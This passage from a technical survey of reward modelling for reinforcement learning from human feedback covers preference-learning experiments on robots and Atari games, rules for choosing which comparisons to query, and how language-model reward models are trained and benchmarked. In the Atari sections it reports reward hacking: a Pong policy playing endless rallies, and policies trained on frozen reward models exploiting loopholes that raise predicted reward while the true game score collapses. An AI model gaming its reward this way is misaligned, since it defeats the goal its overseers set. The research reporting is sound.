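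| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Pukdee and colleagues conclude that a reward model needs both large margins and high connectivity. SHP came second, almost four points behind UltraFeedback, though it would rank last on margins alone and first on connectivity alone. It covers the test comparisons well but has smaller margins, while the two safety datasets have large margins but poor coverage.

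Margin and connectivity together do not fully explain how the datasets rank by accuracy. HH-RLHF has a larger margin and higher connectivity than PKU-SafeRLHF, yet its accuracy was slightly lower. That difference is small enough to be due to chance. UltraFeedback also had an advantage because its training and test pairs came from the same source, and four datasets are too few to separate this from the effect of margins.

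The measurements also have problems. The margins in the table come from the fitted reward models, but the theory uses the true margins, which are unknown. For this test, Pukdee and colleagues defined connectivity so that training data with the same distribution as the test pairs would have a value of 1, but the figure for UltraFeedback is about 0.0009. The estimates may help to rank datasets, but they can't be used to calculate the bound. The correct answers for the test pairs came from another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, so an accuracy of 82.2% means agreement with that model, and agreement with people could be higher or lower.

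### Pretraining, misfit and new responses

The bounds do not account for what a language model has learned before anyone compares its answers. Llama has thousands of features, so the linear bound guarantees very little from 10,000 pairs. The reward models still reached 74% to 82%, probably because a small number of feature combinations determine most of what makes one answer better than another. A bound that counted only those combinations would be much tighter, but nobody knows in advance which ones they are. If developers also train the features, the linear bound no longer applies, and the more general bound has to cover everything the network could represent.

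More data cannot remove the error caused by misfit. In another artificial test, Pukdee and colleagues changed the choice probabilities so that no set of scores could reproduce them, while keeping the best-fitting scores the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the fitted scores came close to the best-fitting ones whether or not the probabilities had been changed. But the average error in the predicted choice probabilities was 6.6 percentage points with the change and 2.8 without it. The researchers suggest that this kind of misfit is likely when someone writes the better response by editing the worse one. If the reward model is too simple to represent the true score, that adds a separate term to their error bound, and low connectivity makes that term larger.

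Connectivity also has to be defined for a particular set of test responses. Training a policy changes which responses matter, so a dataset that covers the starting model's answers well may cover the trained model's answers badly. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four possible responses in which always choosing the one with the highest fitted score loses at least 0.1 in expected true reward, however many comparisons there are. This happens because responses that raters have rarely compared can get scores that are much too high by chance.

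Zhu and colleagues address this by subtracting an allowance for uncertainty from each score before choosing. In the same example, the loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Calculating this allowance exactly is impractical for a neural network. They argue that InstructGPT's penalty for moving away from the starting model has a similar effect because it keeps the policy near responses that the data cover.

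## Learning behaviour from comparisons and choosing which pairs to show

As a policy improves, it starts to behave in ways the first comparisons did not cover. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this in 2017 by collecting comparisons throughout training, and much of the later work on robots and games builds on their method. Because each comparison takes a person's time, researchers have also tried rules for picking the most useful pairs to show, with mixed results.

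### Three processes at once

The backflip experiment described earlier used the method's three processes: the policy practises, a rater compares clips of its behaviour, and training updates the reward model. These processes run at the same time, so the policy keeps practising while the rater compares clips.

The reward model gives a reward to each moment of a clip. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards of two clips, then

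P(clip 1 beats clip 2) = 0.05 + 0.9 × exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model with a lapse rate of 10%. If the clips' total rewards are 3 and 1, the first clip has an 84% chance of winning, and no gap can raise the chance above 95%. Raters judge only whole clips, so it takes many comparisons to work out which moments made a clip win. The model assumes that people judge a clip by its total reward. Some researchers instead assume that people judge it by regret, which is how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible.

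Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, each on its own random resample of the comparisons. They held out about 37% of the data to check each model for overfitting. They then put the three sets of rewards on a common scale and averaged them.

They also collected comparisons faster at the start than later. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons showed a policy that moved at random. In the games, the reward model learned only from the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that old comparisons did not outweigh those about the policy's current behaviour.

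### Robots and Atari games

The researchers first tested the method on tasks that already had a reward function, which they hid from the policy and used to measure success. Eight of these were simulated robot tasks, such as running, hopping and balancing a pole. Contractors read a short description of each task, with advice on what to look for, and took three to five seconds to compare each pair of clips. To compare with the contractors, the researchers also used a simulated rater that always picked the clip with the higher true reward.

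With 700 human comparisons per task, the policies came close to those trained on the true reward, though training was less stable. Human answers were between half as useful and just as useful as simulated ones on every task except Ant, a four-legged robot, where they were more useful, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. With 1,400 simulated answers, the policies did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. The researchers suggest that the learned reward was also higher for behaviour that usually leads to success, which makes learning easier.

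The seven Atari games were harder, and the results were mixed. With a simulated rater, 3,300 comparisons were enough to match or nearly match training on the game score in *BeamRider* and *Pong*. In *Seaquest* and *Q\*bert* the policy learned more slowly but eventually came close to the performance of training on the score. In *Space Invaders* and *Breakout* it improved a lot but never reached that level.

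The researchers collected 5,500 human comparisons per game. Policies trained on these often did about as well as policies trained on 40% fewer comparisons from a simulated rater. In *Q\*bert* the policy never completed the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game *Enduro*, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking other cars, and the policy did better than one trained on the game's score with a similar algorithm. Each human result comes from a single run, so luck could account for some of these differences.

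The method is mainly meant to teach behaviour that has no reward function. Besides the backflip, the researchers used 800 comparisons to teach a two-legged robot to run on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach the *Enduro* policy to drive level with other cars instead of passing them. They made the comparisons themselves, so the tests do not show how quickly an outsider could teach the same behaviour.

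The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for one Atari game cost about $25. Asking for fewer comparisons could save little money in these experiments, though it could save much more where the raters are experts.

### Endless rallies in *Pong*

Christiano and colleagues also tested the method with simulated answers, removing one part at a time. The most striking failure came when they collected all the comparisons at the start. The reward model then captured only part of the goal. In *Pong*, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it played extremely long rallies repeating the same sequence of shots.

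Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) found a similar problem in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, even with reward models from successful runs. They froze these models and trained new policies on them from scratch. In three of nine games, the new policies exploited loopholes that raised the predicted reward while the game score collapsed. When comparisons continue during training, a rater sees such behaviour soon after it appears and can judge it worse.

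In the robot tasks, comparing single frames instead of clips would have required many more comparisons to reach the same results. The reward model learned more per comparison from longer clips, but less per frame. Raters needed some time to understand what was happening in even a short clip, and beyond that their time grew roughly in line with the clip's length. The researchers therefore chose the shortest clips for which this initial time no longer dominated the total rating time.

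### Demonstrations, exploration and imperfect raters

A policy that starts by moving at random gives raters little to choose between. In some games it may never reach the first reward, so no clip shows any progress. Ibarz and colleagues addressed this by first training the policy to imitate recorded demonstrations of human play. In *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, which require long exploration, the policy made no progress with comparisons alone but did when demonstrations were added. Across the nine games, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

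These experiments used at most 6,800 comparisons per game. When the researchers added demonstrations, and preference pairs that automatically ranked them above the policy's early attempts, 3,400 comparisons were enough for the worst game's score to exceed the median game's score from 6,800 comparisons without demonstrations, with all games put on a common scale. In *Enduro*, however, the human expert played rather badly, and starting from those demonstrations made the policy worse.

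*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) avoided the need for demonstrations. Before asking raters for any comparisons, the researchers trained the policy to seek out situations unlike those it had already been in, so the first clips raters saw were varied. During this stage, the reward for a situation was the logarithm of its distance from its k-th nearest neighbour among earlier situations.

Their second change let the policy learn repeatedly from stored experience, which takes far less practice than learning only from new experience. The stored rewards go out of date whenever the reward model changes, so they recalculated all of them after each update.

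With 1,400 answers from a simulated rater that never made mistakes, *PEBBLE* performed as well on three walking and running tasks as the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward. An updated version of the 2017 method, given at least as many answers, did not perform as well as its own learning algorithm trained on the true reward. People also taught the robots new behaviours, such as waving a leg, in at most an hour.

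Real raters make mistakes, so Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built simulated raters with different flaws. One chose according to the Bradley–Terry model, one gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, and one paid most attention to the end of each clip. Others called close pairs a tie or skipped pairs in which neither clip showed the desired behaviour. The older method and *PEBBLE* both often did badly with the first two raters. Reversing 10% of answers is equivalent to a lapse rate of 20%, twice the rate that Christiano's method assumed. Ties and skipped pairs did not cause this problem, and on a hard task with a four-legged robot they led to better results than perfect forced choices.

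### Rules for choosing a pair

The ideal query selection rule would show the pair whose answer is likely to improve the final policy most. Finding that pair would require training a new policy for every possible answer to every candidate pair, which is far too slow. Practical rules use measures that are faster to compute, and many begin with several reward models that fit the existing comparisons about equally well.

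Christiano and colleagues chose which pairs to show by *ensemble disagreement*. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and used each of the three reward models in the ensemble to predict the rater's choice. Raters saw the pairs for which the predictions had the highest variance.

*Volume removal* gives each possible reward model a weight. An answer multiplies each weight by the probability that the model gave to that answer, so models that predicted it badly lose most of their weight. If p̄ is the average predicted chance that the first option wins, the weight removed in the worse of the two cases is

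min(p̄, 1 − p̄).

The rule picks the pair for which this is largest. That is always the pair whose average prediction is closest to 50%.

*Expected information gain* measures how much the answer is likely to reduce uncertainty about which reward model is right:

information gain = H(p̄) − average of H(p) over the models,

where p is one model's prediction and H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). H is the entropy of an answer in bits. It is 1 for a coin flip and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term is the total uncertainty about the answer. The second is the part that comes from the rater's inconsistency, which would remain even if the right reward model were known.

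Some rules use only the first term. *Entropy sampling* picks the pair with the largest H(p̄). The Swiss InfoGain method uses p(1 − p) instead, which ranks pairs in the same order.

*Experimental design* takes its criteria from an older branch of statistics. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, applied them to the linear rewards described earlier. If x is the list of differences between two options' features, the Fisher information from a set of comparisons is the matrix

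I = sum over pairs of p(1 − p) x xᵀ.

Large entries in this matrix mean that the comparisons determine the feature weights precisely. A D-optimal design uses the pairs that maximise the determinant of the matrix, which shrinks the volume of the region of plausible weights. A G-optimal design minimises the largest uncertainty in any prediction.

### One choice between two pairs

Suppose three equally plausible reward models score a backflip as a weighted sum of the jump's height and the steadiness of the landing. The weight on height is 2.2 higher than the weight on steadiness in the first model, 1.4 higher in the second, and 1.4 lower in the third. We have time to ask about only one of two pairs of clips. In each pair, one clip has the higher jump and the other has the steadier landing. The clips differ by 0.1 units on each feature in the first pair and by 1 unit on each in the second.

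| | Small difference | Large difference |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance that the higher jump wins | 55.5%, 53.5%, 46.5% | 90%, 80%, 20% |
| Variance of the predictions | 0.001 | 0.096 |
| Weight removed in the worse case | 48% | 37% |
| Entropy of the average prediction | 0.999 bits | 0.948 bits |
| Expected information gain | 0.004 bits | 0.31 bits |
| Determinant for a D-optimal design | 1.005 | 1.46 |

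(The determinants assume a little prior knowledge, represented by adding an identity matrix to the Fisher information.)

Volume removal and entropy sampling choose the pair with the small difference, and the other three rules choose the pair with the large difference, which is the better one to show. If the rater prefers the steadier landing in that pair, the weights of the three models go from a third each to 9%, 18% and 73%. If the rater is shown the other pair and picks the higher jump, the weights only move to 36%, 34% and 30%.

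Two identical clips would be an even worse question. Every reward model predicts 50% for them, so volume removal gives them its highest possible score, although their expected information gain is zero. A rule based only on the average prediction cannot distinguish a question on which the reward models disagree from one that nobody can answer.

Selecting many pairs at once can also be redundant, because the highest-scoring pairs may all give nearly the same information. The determinant accounts for this redundancy. Asking about the large difference twice raises it to 1.93, while replacing the second question with an equally uncertain one about a clip that is better by 1 unit on both features raises it to 2.14.

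Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that D-optimal and G-optimal designs can waste questions on pairs whose order is already clear. Suppose the margin of one pair lies somewhere between 1 and 5, and that of another between −0.5 and 1. The first margin is less certain, but its whole range is positive, so only the second pair's order is in doubt. Zhao and Jun therefore divide the uncertainty of each margin by its size and choose questions that reduce the largest of these ratios. They prove that, for margins of limited size, the main term in the number of questions is close to the minimum possible. They also report better efficiency than existing methods on real preference datasets. However, their method aims to order every pair correctly, even though mistaking the order of two nearly equal answers does little harm to a policy.

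All these rules need some comparisons before they can usefully choose the next one. The tournament method in *Selection by pairwise comparisons with limited resources* starts with random pairs and switches to informative ones once the results connect all the items. It also assumes that the spread of the items' strengths is known in advance, which is rarely true.

### Tests on robots, games and rankings

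In the first test of choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement, Christiano and colleagues found that it performed worse than random choice in some tasks, and they called it a crude approximation. Ibarz and colleagues later found no improvement over random pairs and dropped the method, partly because the extra reward models slowed training.

*PEBBLE* had more success with the four-legged robot, where disagreement and entropy sampling both beat random pairs, but they gave no extra benefit in two simpler tasks. The *B-Pref* experiments confirmed the gain for the four-legged robot, even when the simulated rater could declare ties. The uncertainty rules produced more ties than random selection but still led to better policies. Choosing pairs to cover as many different kinds of behaviour as possible was slower than choosing at random and no better.

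Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) claim that choosing pairs well can greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed, based on a simulation in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*. They gave 100 items random true scores and measured how closely various methods could recover them. Their Swiss InfoGain method works in rounds, like a Swiss chess tournament. After each round it updates Elo ratings, pairs items with large p(1 − p) and discards pairs whose result is nearly certain. It needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while a Bradley–Terry model fitted to random pairs needed more than 17,500 to overtake it. They describe this as an 86% gain in efficiency.

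Better pairing can explain only part of that gain. On the Elo scale, with the simulation's spread of scores, a random pair has an average p(1 − p) of about 0.17, compared with 0.25 for an even match. Ignoring ties, a random comparison gives about two thirds as much information as the best possible one, so perfect pairing would save roughly a third of the comparisons. The rest of the gain probably comes from differences in how the methods turn results into scores. The budget is also unclear, because another part of the paper gives it as about 550 comparisons. The simulation did not train a language model or a policy, and the method cannot score an item that nobody has compared.

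In a small experiment, adaptive pairing made almost no difference. Sato (2025), in *Interestingness First Classifiers*, asked a language model which of two facts would be the more interesting basis for a prediction, such as using a room's humidity to predict whether it is occupied. With budgets from 8 to 256 comparisons, an adaptive ranking method estimated the scores about as accurately as counting wins in random pairs. Counting wins was also faster because the comparisons could run in parallel. The two datasets had only five and seven facts, so an adaptive method had few comparisons to skip.

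### Tests on language models

The language-model tests of 2025 and 2026 used many more comparisons than the robot experiments, often tens of thousands. In the tests described here, reward models or language models replaced human raters, so the results do not show how people respond to the selected pairs, which may be harder to judge than random ones.

Shen and colleagues compared eight selection methods on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, using answers from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each round, they drew 500 prompts and formed about 20,000 candidate pairs of answers, from which each method selected between 125 and 1,000. They used an existing reward model to label the preferred answer in each selected pair, then retrained a small network on all the pairs labelled so far. They tested the network on new prompts, measuring how well it ranked 500 answers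 to each prompt and how good its top-ranked answer was.

D-optimal designs gave better and more stable results than the other methods. In a two-dimensional example, entropy sampling behaved much like random selection, while the D-optimal design compared varied points with one another. Small batches with frequent retraining worked better than large ones. Every method improved when comparisons between answers to different prompts were allowed. The experiment tested only how well the reward model ranked and picked answers, and did not train a policy on its scores.

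In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained policies and found that several well-known rules for choosing pairs were worse than random selection. For each of about 60,000 prompts, 30 language models wrote answers, a selection rule picked two, and a language model judged which was better. The researchers used the resulting pairs to train a reward model and, separately, to fine-tune a language model with direct preference optimisation (DPO). The table shows the gains over the starting model in percentage points. They treat differences below 0.8 points for the fine-tuned model and 2 points for the reward model as noise.

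| How the pair was chosen | Fine-tuned model, average of four tests | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two answers likely to be the best (DTS) | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Likely best against likely worst (DRTS) | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| A large model's answer against a small one's, without a judge | 13.7 | 10.0 |

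The rules for selecting pairs with large gaps in quality did best overall. Fine-tuning on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected this way worked better than fine-tuning on 60,000 random pairs. The reduction in data was much smaller for the reward model, which needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match training on a full dataset collected without active selection.

These results seem to contradict the idea that close pairs are the most informative. Melikidze and colleagues explain that a clear gap gives a less noisy signal. The judge scored each answer separately, so small scoring errors could easily decide which answer in a close pair scored higher. DPO also trains the model to make the rejected answer less likely relative to the chosen one. If both answers are good, this pushes the model away from a good answer.

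The last row of the table supports this explanation. Always preferring the large model's answer produced the best fine-tuned model, even though nobody had judged any of the pairs. The same data produced the worst reward model, perhaps because all the answers came from the same two models. Pairs that are useful for fine-tuning may therefore be much less useful for learning what people prefer.

Most of the advantage came from two of the four tests. On AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges answers to general requests, pairing the likely best answer with the likely worst gained 25.9 points, compared with 7.7 for random selection. On school mathematics, the gains were 5.5 and 2.4. The procedure required answers from 30 models for every prompt, so it saves money only when judging answers costs more than generating them.

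Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) report a less favourable result in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They used DPO to train a policy on pairs of answers it had just written. Their rule first picked the prompts where the policy's answers were least predictable, then the pairs with the largest predicted gap. Across several models, tasks and judges, the rule did not consistently beat random selection, measured by how often judges preferred the trained policy to the starting model. Each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long as with random selection.

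Both teams tested rules that favour large gaps but reached opposite conclusions, possibly because the available answers differed. Melikidze's rules picked from the answers of 30 models of very different quality, while Oh's rule picked from the answers of a single policy. Oh and colleagues suggest that a modern language model's own answers are already varied and relevant enough for random pairs to work well, but they tested only one rule, on models with at most 7 billion parameters.

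Selecting pairs sometimes prevented a serious failure. When Oh and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma-2B, to be harmless, some runs with random pairs badly damaged its general abilities. With one of the judges, its average accuracy on standard tests fell by 9.6 percentage points with random pairs (standard deviation between runs 15.9) and rose by 0.1 points with selected pairs (standard deviation 0.4). The difference was much smaller for the stronger models.

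Selecting prompts before generating any answers can also reduce computation. In *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate how much a preference pair would change the current policy, and use this to decide which prompts are worth answering. They report that this cut computation to a third without making training less effective. They also criticise choosing pairs by their score gap alone, because the policy learns nothing from a pair with a clear gap if it already strongly favours the better answer.

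## Reward models for language models

Developers build a reward model for chatbot answers by starting with a language model, which has already learned a great deal about text, and training it on preference pairs to predict which answers people choose.

### Replacing the last layer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. After each token it computes a few thousand features that summarise the text so far, and its last layer turns these into a score for every token that could come next. To build a reward model, developers replace that layer with a much smaller one that outputs a single number, a weighted sum of the features at the last token. This number is the reward for the whole response to the prompt.

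Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, built reward models this way to judge summaries of Reddit posts. They began with a model that could already write such summaries and gave the new layer random weights. For each preference pair, the computer scores the chosen and the rejected response separately with the same network, then subtracts the second score from the first. If the gap is Δ, the loss is

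−log σ(Δ) = log(1 + exp(−Δ)),

where σ is the logistic function. Since σ(Δ) is the Bradley–Terry probability of the rater's choice, minimising the total loss is the same as maximising the likelihood. Training changes the network's weights a little at a time to reduce the loss. The strength of a pair's push on the two scores is the slope of the loss, which has size 1 − σ(Δ). This is the probability that the model gave to the response the rater rejected.

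| Gap Δ | Predicted chance of the rater's choice | Loss | Strength of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 | 0.88 |

In a batch of these three pairs, the wrongly ordered one supplies about two thirds of the total push, and the pair with a gap of 3 supplies less than 4%. Training therefore mostly corrects the model's mistakes, and pairs it already orders correctly by a wide margin have almost no effect.

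Training treats a rater's careless click as a mistake by the model, so the click produces the same strong push. With enough data, these pushes balance out. Suppose the model predicts a gap of 3 for 1,000 different pairs, and raters choose the lower-scoring response in 47 of them. Those 47 pairs push the gap down with a total strength of about 45, and the other 953 push it up by the same amount, so the gap stays at 3. A large network can also lower its loss by memorising the 47 exceptions, which doesn't help with new responses. This is one reason developers usually train on the data only once, a practice Lambert describes in *Reward Modeling*, another chapter of the RLHF textbook.

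Some developers have changed the loss to account for the strength of a preference. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin m, larger for stronger preferences, from the gap Δ between the preferred and rejected responses' scores, which made the loss −log σ(Δ − m). With m = 3, a gap of 3 has a loss of 0.69 instead of 0.05, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. Lambert reports that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because its benefit shrank as training scaled up.

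The loss depends only on differences between scores, so developers must choose a zero point. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the summaries people wrote of their own posts averaged zero.

### Splitting rankings into pairs

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) collected comparisons faster for InstructGPT by having raters rank four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each prompt supplied between 6 and 36 comparisons.

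At first the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. Each of a prompt's K responses occurs in K − 1 pairs, so the model trained on the same text up to eight times. They solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together and averaging their losses. The model then scores each response once and receives one combined update, which took less computation and made it much more accurate on new comparisons. Averaging also stops a prompt with 36 pairs from counting six times as much as a prompt with 6.

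InstructGPT's reward data covered 33,000 prompts, each with a ranking of several responses, which implies between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. The number of separate judgements was much smaller, because pairs from the same ranking are closely related. Dataset sizes are therefore hard to compare unless the pairs were collected in the same way.

### The first accuracy curves

Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries, which took raters thousands of hours. They then trained seven reward models, ranging from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8.

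Other early datasets were similar in size. *WebGPT* (2021), a project to answer questions using a web browser, released 19,578 comparisons. It trained on ties as if the rater had a 50% chance of choosing each answer.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used about 162,000 comparisons from conversations with Anthropic's models. In 118,000 of them, raters picked the more helpful response. In the other 44,000, they tried to provoke harmful responses and picked the more harmful one. The researchers found that, for helpfulness comparisons alone, held-out accuracy roughly followed

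accuracy = 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000),

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of comparisons. If the logarithms are natural ones, doubling the data adds 1.0 percentage point, almost the same as for summaries. Doubling the model's size adds only 0.5.

On this curve, a model with 100 billion parameters reaches 72% accuracy with 80,000 comparisons and would need about 17 million to reach 80%. That is a long extrapolation, and disagreement between raters may stop accuracy from improving well before then. The curve also fits some data badly. When Bai and colleagues trained on Stiennon's summaries, accuracy changed abruptly between models with a few hundred million parameters and those with a few billion.

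More recent comparisons of datasets also found no general relationship between the amount of data and reward model performance. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) describes tests on four datasets with between 30,000 and 200,000 examples. The gain from extra data depended on the dataset, and more data sometimes lowered the score on RewardBench, a general test of reward models.

### Fifteen million forum votes

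Paying people for millions of comparisons is expensive, so researchers have looked for preferences that people have already expressed. Bai and colleagues trained their reward models first on comparisons made from websites such as Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, and then on their raters' choices. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) scaled this up to 15 million preference pairs from Stack Exchange. Each pair consisted of two answers to the same question, and the one with more net votes was treated as the chosen answer. Votes are weaker evidence than forced choices because voters didn't have to compare the two answers, and older answers have had more time to collect votes.

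The researchers trained models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on these pairs and measured the loss on other datasets. What the extra data did depended on the test:

- The loss fell steadily for every size of model on pairs in which one answer had a planted error or was well written but off the topic.
- On pairs with a checkable answer, such as mathematics and code, the 72-billion-parameter model kept improving. The 7-billion model improved on some tests and got worse on others, and the smallest did not improve on any.
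- On pairs that people or GPT-4 had judged by general preference, the loss soon stopped falling or even rose, whatever the size of the model.

Wang, Lin and colleagues suspect that the last result comes partly from style, because the models came to favour long answers less while some of the judges still favoured them. Correcting for length and formatting made the largest model better than the 7-billion-parameter one on most of these tests, but more training data still didn't help. Stack Exchange voters and the people who judge chatbots may want different things, in which case more votes cannot remove the difference.

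Training on forum votes first helps more when the set of comparisons used afterward is small. The researchers fine-tuned the 72-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 7,000 comparisons by trained raters. Starting from the forum-trained model instead of the plain language model raised accuracy on pairs of computer programs from 60.8% to 69.3%. With a dataset of 800,000 pairs, the same change raised accuracy only from 72.2% to 73.5%.

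Performance depended heavily on which site the votes came from. A model trained on 800,000 pairs from Stack Exchange scored 84.4% on RewardBench, while models trained on the same number of pairs from Reddit and Quora scored 77.0% and 69.0%. Training on pairs from Stack Exchange's mathematics board alone worked almost as well as training on pairs from all of Stack Exchange, even on general preferences.

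### Filtering against volume

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest evidence that filtering preference data can help more than adding to it. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, they gathered 40 million preference pairs, many labelled by language models, from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million after checking.

In the first stage of checking, human raters verified a small set of pairs. They could use search engines and language models, but had to make the final decision themselves. The researchers trained a reward model, tested it on these verified pairs and looked for similar pairs in the unchecked data. They retrieved eight pairs for each one the model got wrong. For each one it got right, they retrieved fewer the more confident it was, such as four if it gave the correct choice a 60% chance and one at 90%. Several language models then labelled the retrieved pairs, with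 similar human-verified examples in the prompt. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs.

In the automatic second stage, the researchers could keep a pair without relabelling it if the best reward model from the first stage agreed with its original label. Otherwise, language models decided. A second reward model, trained only on pairs people had verified, provided another check.

In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve the reward model, while adding checked pairs kept improving it. About 290,000 checked pairs, 1.8% of a 16-million-pair collection, were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. The researchers could also use many of the pairs they had discarded by swapping the chosen and rejected responses, which suggests that the labels were often wrong but the responses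 were still useful.

They also used one round of the first stage to test which part of the checking mattered. Filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-verified examples raised the score 0.9 points above filtering by language models alone.

Human raters were much less useful without help. In a separate test, raters who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the score by 0.4 points, from 71.0 to 71.4. A written description of what a good response needed increased the gain to 1.1 points, and search engines and other tools increased it to 3.2. The three groups of pairs already differed by up to 0.6 points before the test, so the 0.4-point gain may not be real. The 3.2-point gain probably came from raters checking which answer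 was correct rather than from the model learning their tastes.

Volume can still be useful, since the final model used 26 million pairs and checked data kept helping throughout. The results do not separate the effect of better labels from that of choosing pairs like those the model got wrong.

### Testing a reward model

The simplest test of a reward model is its accuracy on held-out data, but the result depends on what the developers hold out. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of raters in those four groups 72.4% of the time and those of raters in the remaining group 69.6% of the time. The small drop suggests that the models mostly learned preferences the raters shared, though the same company had selected and instructed all the raters.

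Stiennon and colleagues trained their larger reward model only on summaries of Reddit posts, then tested it on summaries of news articles. The model agreed with raters on 66.5% of comparisons between the news summaries, while two raters agreed with each other 66.9% of the time.

Accuracy measures only whether a reward model ranks two responses in the right order. The model should also be calibrated, so that responses given an 80% chance of winning do win about 80% of the time. Bai and colleagues found that their helpfulness model was very well calibrated, while a model trained on both helpfulness and harm was slightly underconfident. Accuracy fell when both responses had high scores. Such responses are closer in quality, and the training data contained fewer pairs of them. An improved policy, however, will produce mostly high-scoring responses.

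Public benchmarks let developers compare reward models on the same pairs. The first widely used one, RewardBench, tests chat, safety and reasoning. By 2025 many models scored above 90% on it, but Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that models that rose from about 80% to over 90% often did no better on seven newer tests. RewardBench 2 is harder partly because the model must pick the best of several responses. If a reward model has a 90% chance of ranking the best response above any one of three others, and its errors are independent, it ranks that response first only about 73% of the time.

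The table gives some of the scores Liu, Zeng and colleagues reported in July 2025. The third column of scores uses users' choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots. JudgeBench uses difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

| Model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Users' choices | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as a judge | 86.7 | 64.9 | 67.7 | 59.8 |
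| INF-ORM, 70 billion parameters | 95.1 | 76.5 | 64.2 | 70.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, from Qwen3 8B | 93.7 | 78.2 | 70.6 | 73.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, from Llama 3.1 8B | 96.4 | 84.1 | 77.3 | 80.0 |
| The same, with swapped pairs added | 97.8 | 86.5 | 79.8 | 83.4 |

The two middle Skywork models have about the same number of parameters and were trained on the same 26 million pairs, but their RewardBench 2 scores differ by almost six points. The choice of starting model can therefore matter as much as a large change in the data. The best models scored lowest in the category for following precise instructions, where the Llama version scored 66.2% and earlier reward models that output a single number scored below 50%.

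These scores are more than a year old, and the general-purpose judges in the table are now several generations out of date. Skywork-Reward-V2 is less outdated. Pukdee and colleagues used it in 2026 to supply the correct answers for their own tests. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) presents a new kind of reward model that averages at most 68.9% across three benchmarks, while the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 averages 82.4% on the same three. The two papers report nearly identical scores for an older model, so their results seem comparable.

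High scores can also come from contamination, where test questions or close copies of them get into the training data. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* leaves RewardBench out of its preferred average for this reason. On harder comparisons, such as the TASTE pairs described earlier, even the best model tested in 2026 fell well short of human experts. A high score on any of these tests does not by itself show that a policy trained on the reward model will be good.

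### Classifiers and score distributions

Reward models can also be trained on preference pairs without the Bradley–Terry loss. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) point out that a reward model used to pick the best response only has to rank responses correctly. They therefore split each pair and trained an ordinary classifier to predict whether a single response was the preferred one, without showing it the other response. The classifier's log-odds that a response was preferred serve as the reward.

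Classifiers and reward models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss were tested in more than 12,000 runs, with 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. Each model picked the response it scored highest out of 500 for a prompt. Classifiers generally picked better responses, especially when many labels were wrong, but the Bradley–Terry loss did better when fewer than 10% were wrong. The agreement figures for InstructGPT's raters imply that at least 16% of individual choices went against the majority, so real data may have enough wrong labels to favour classifiers.

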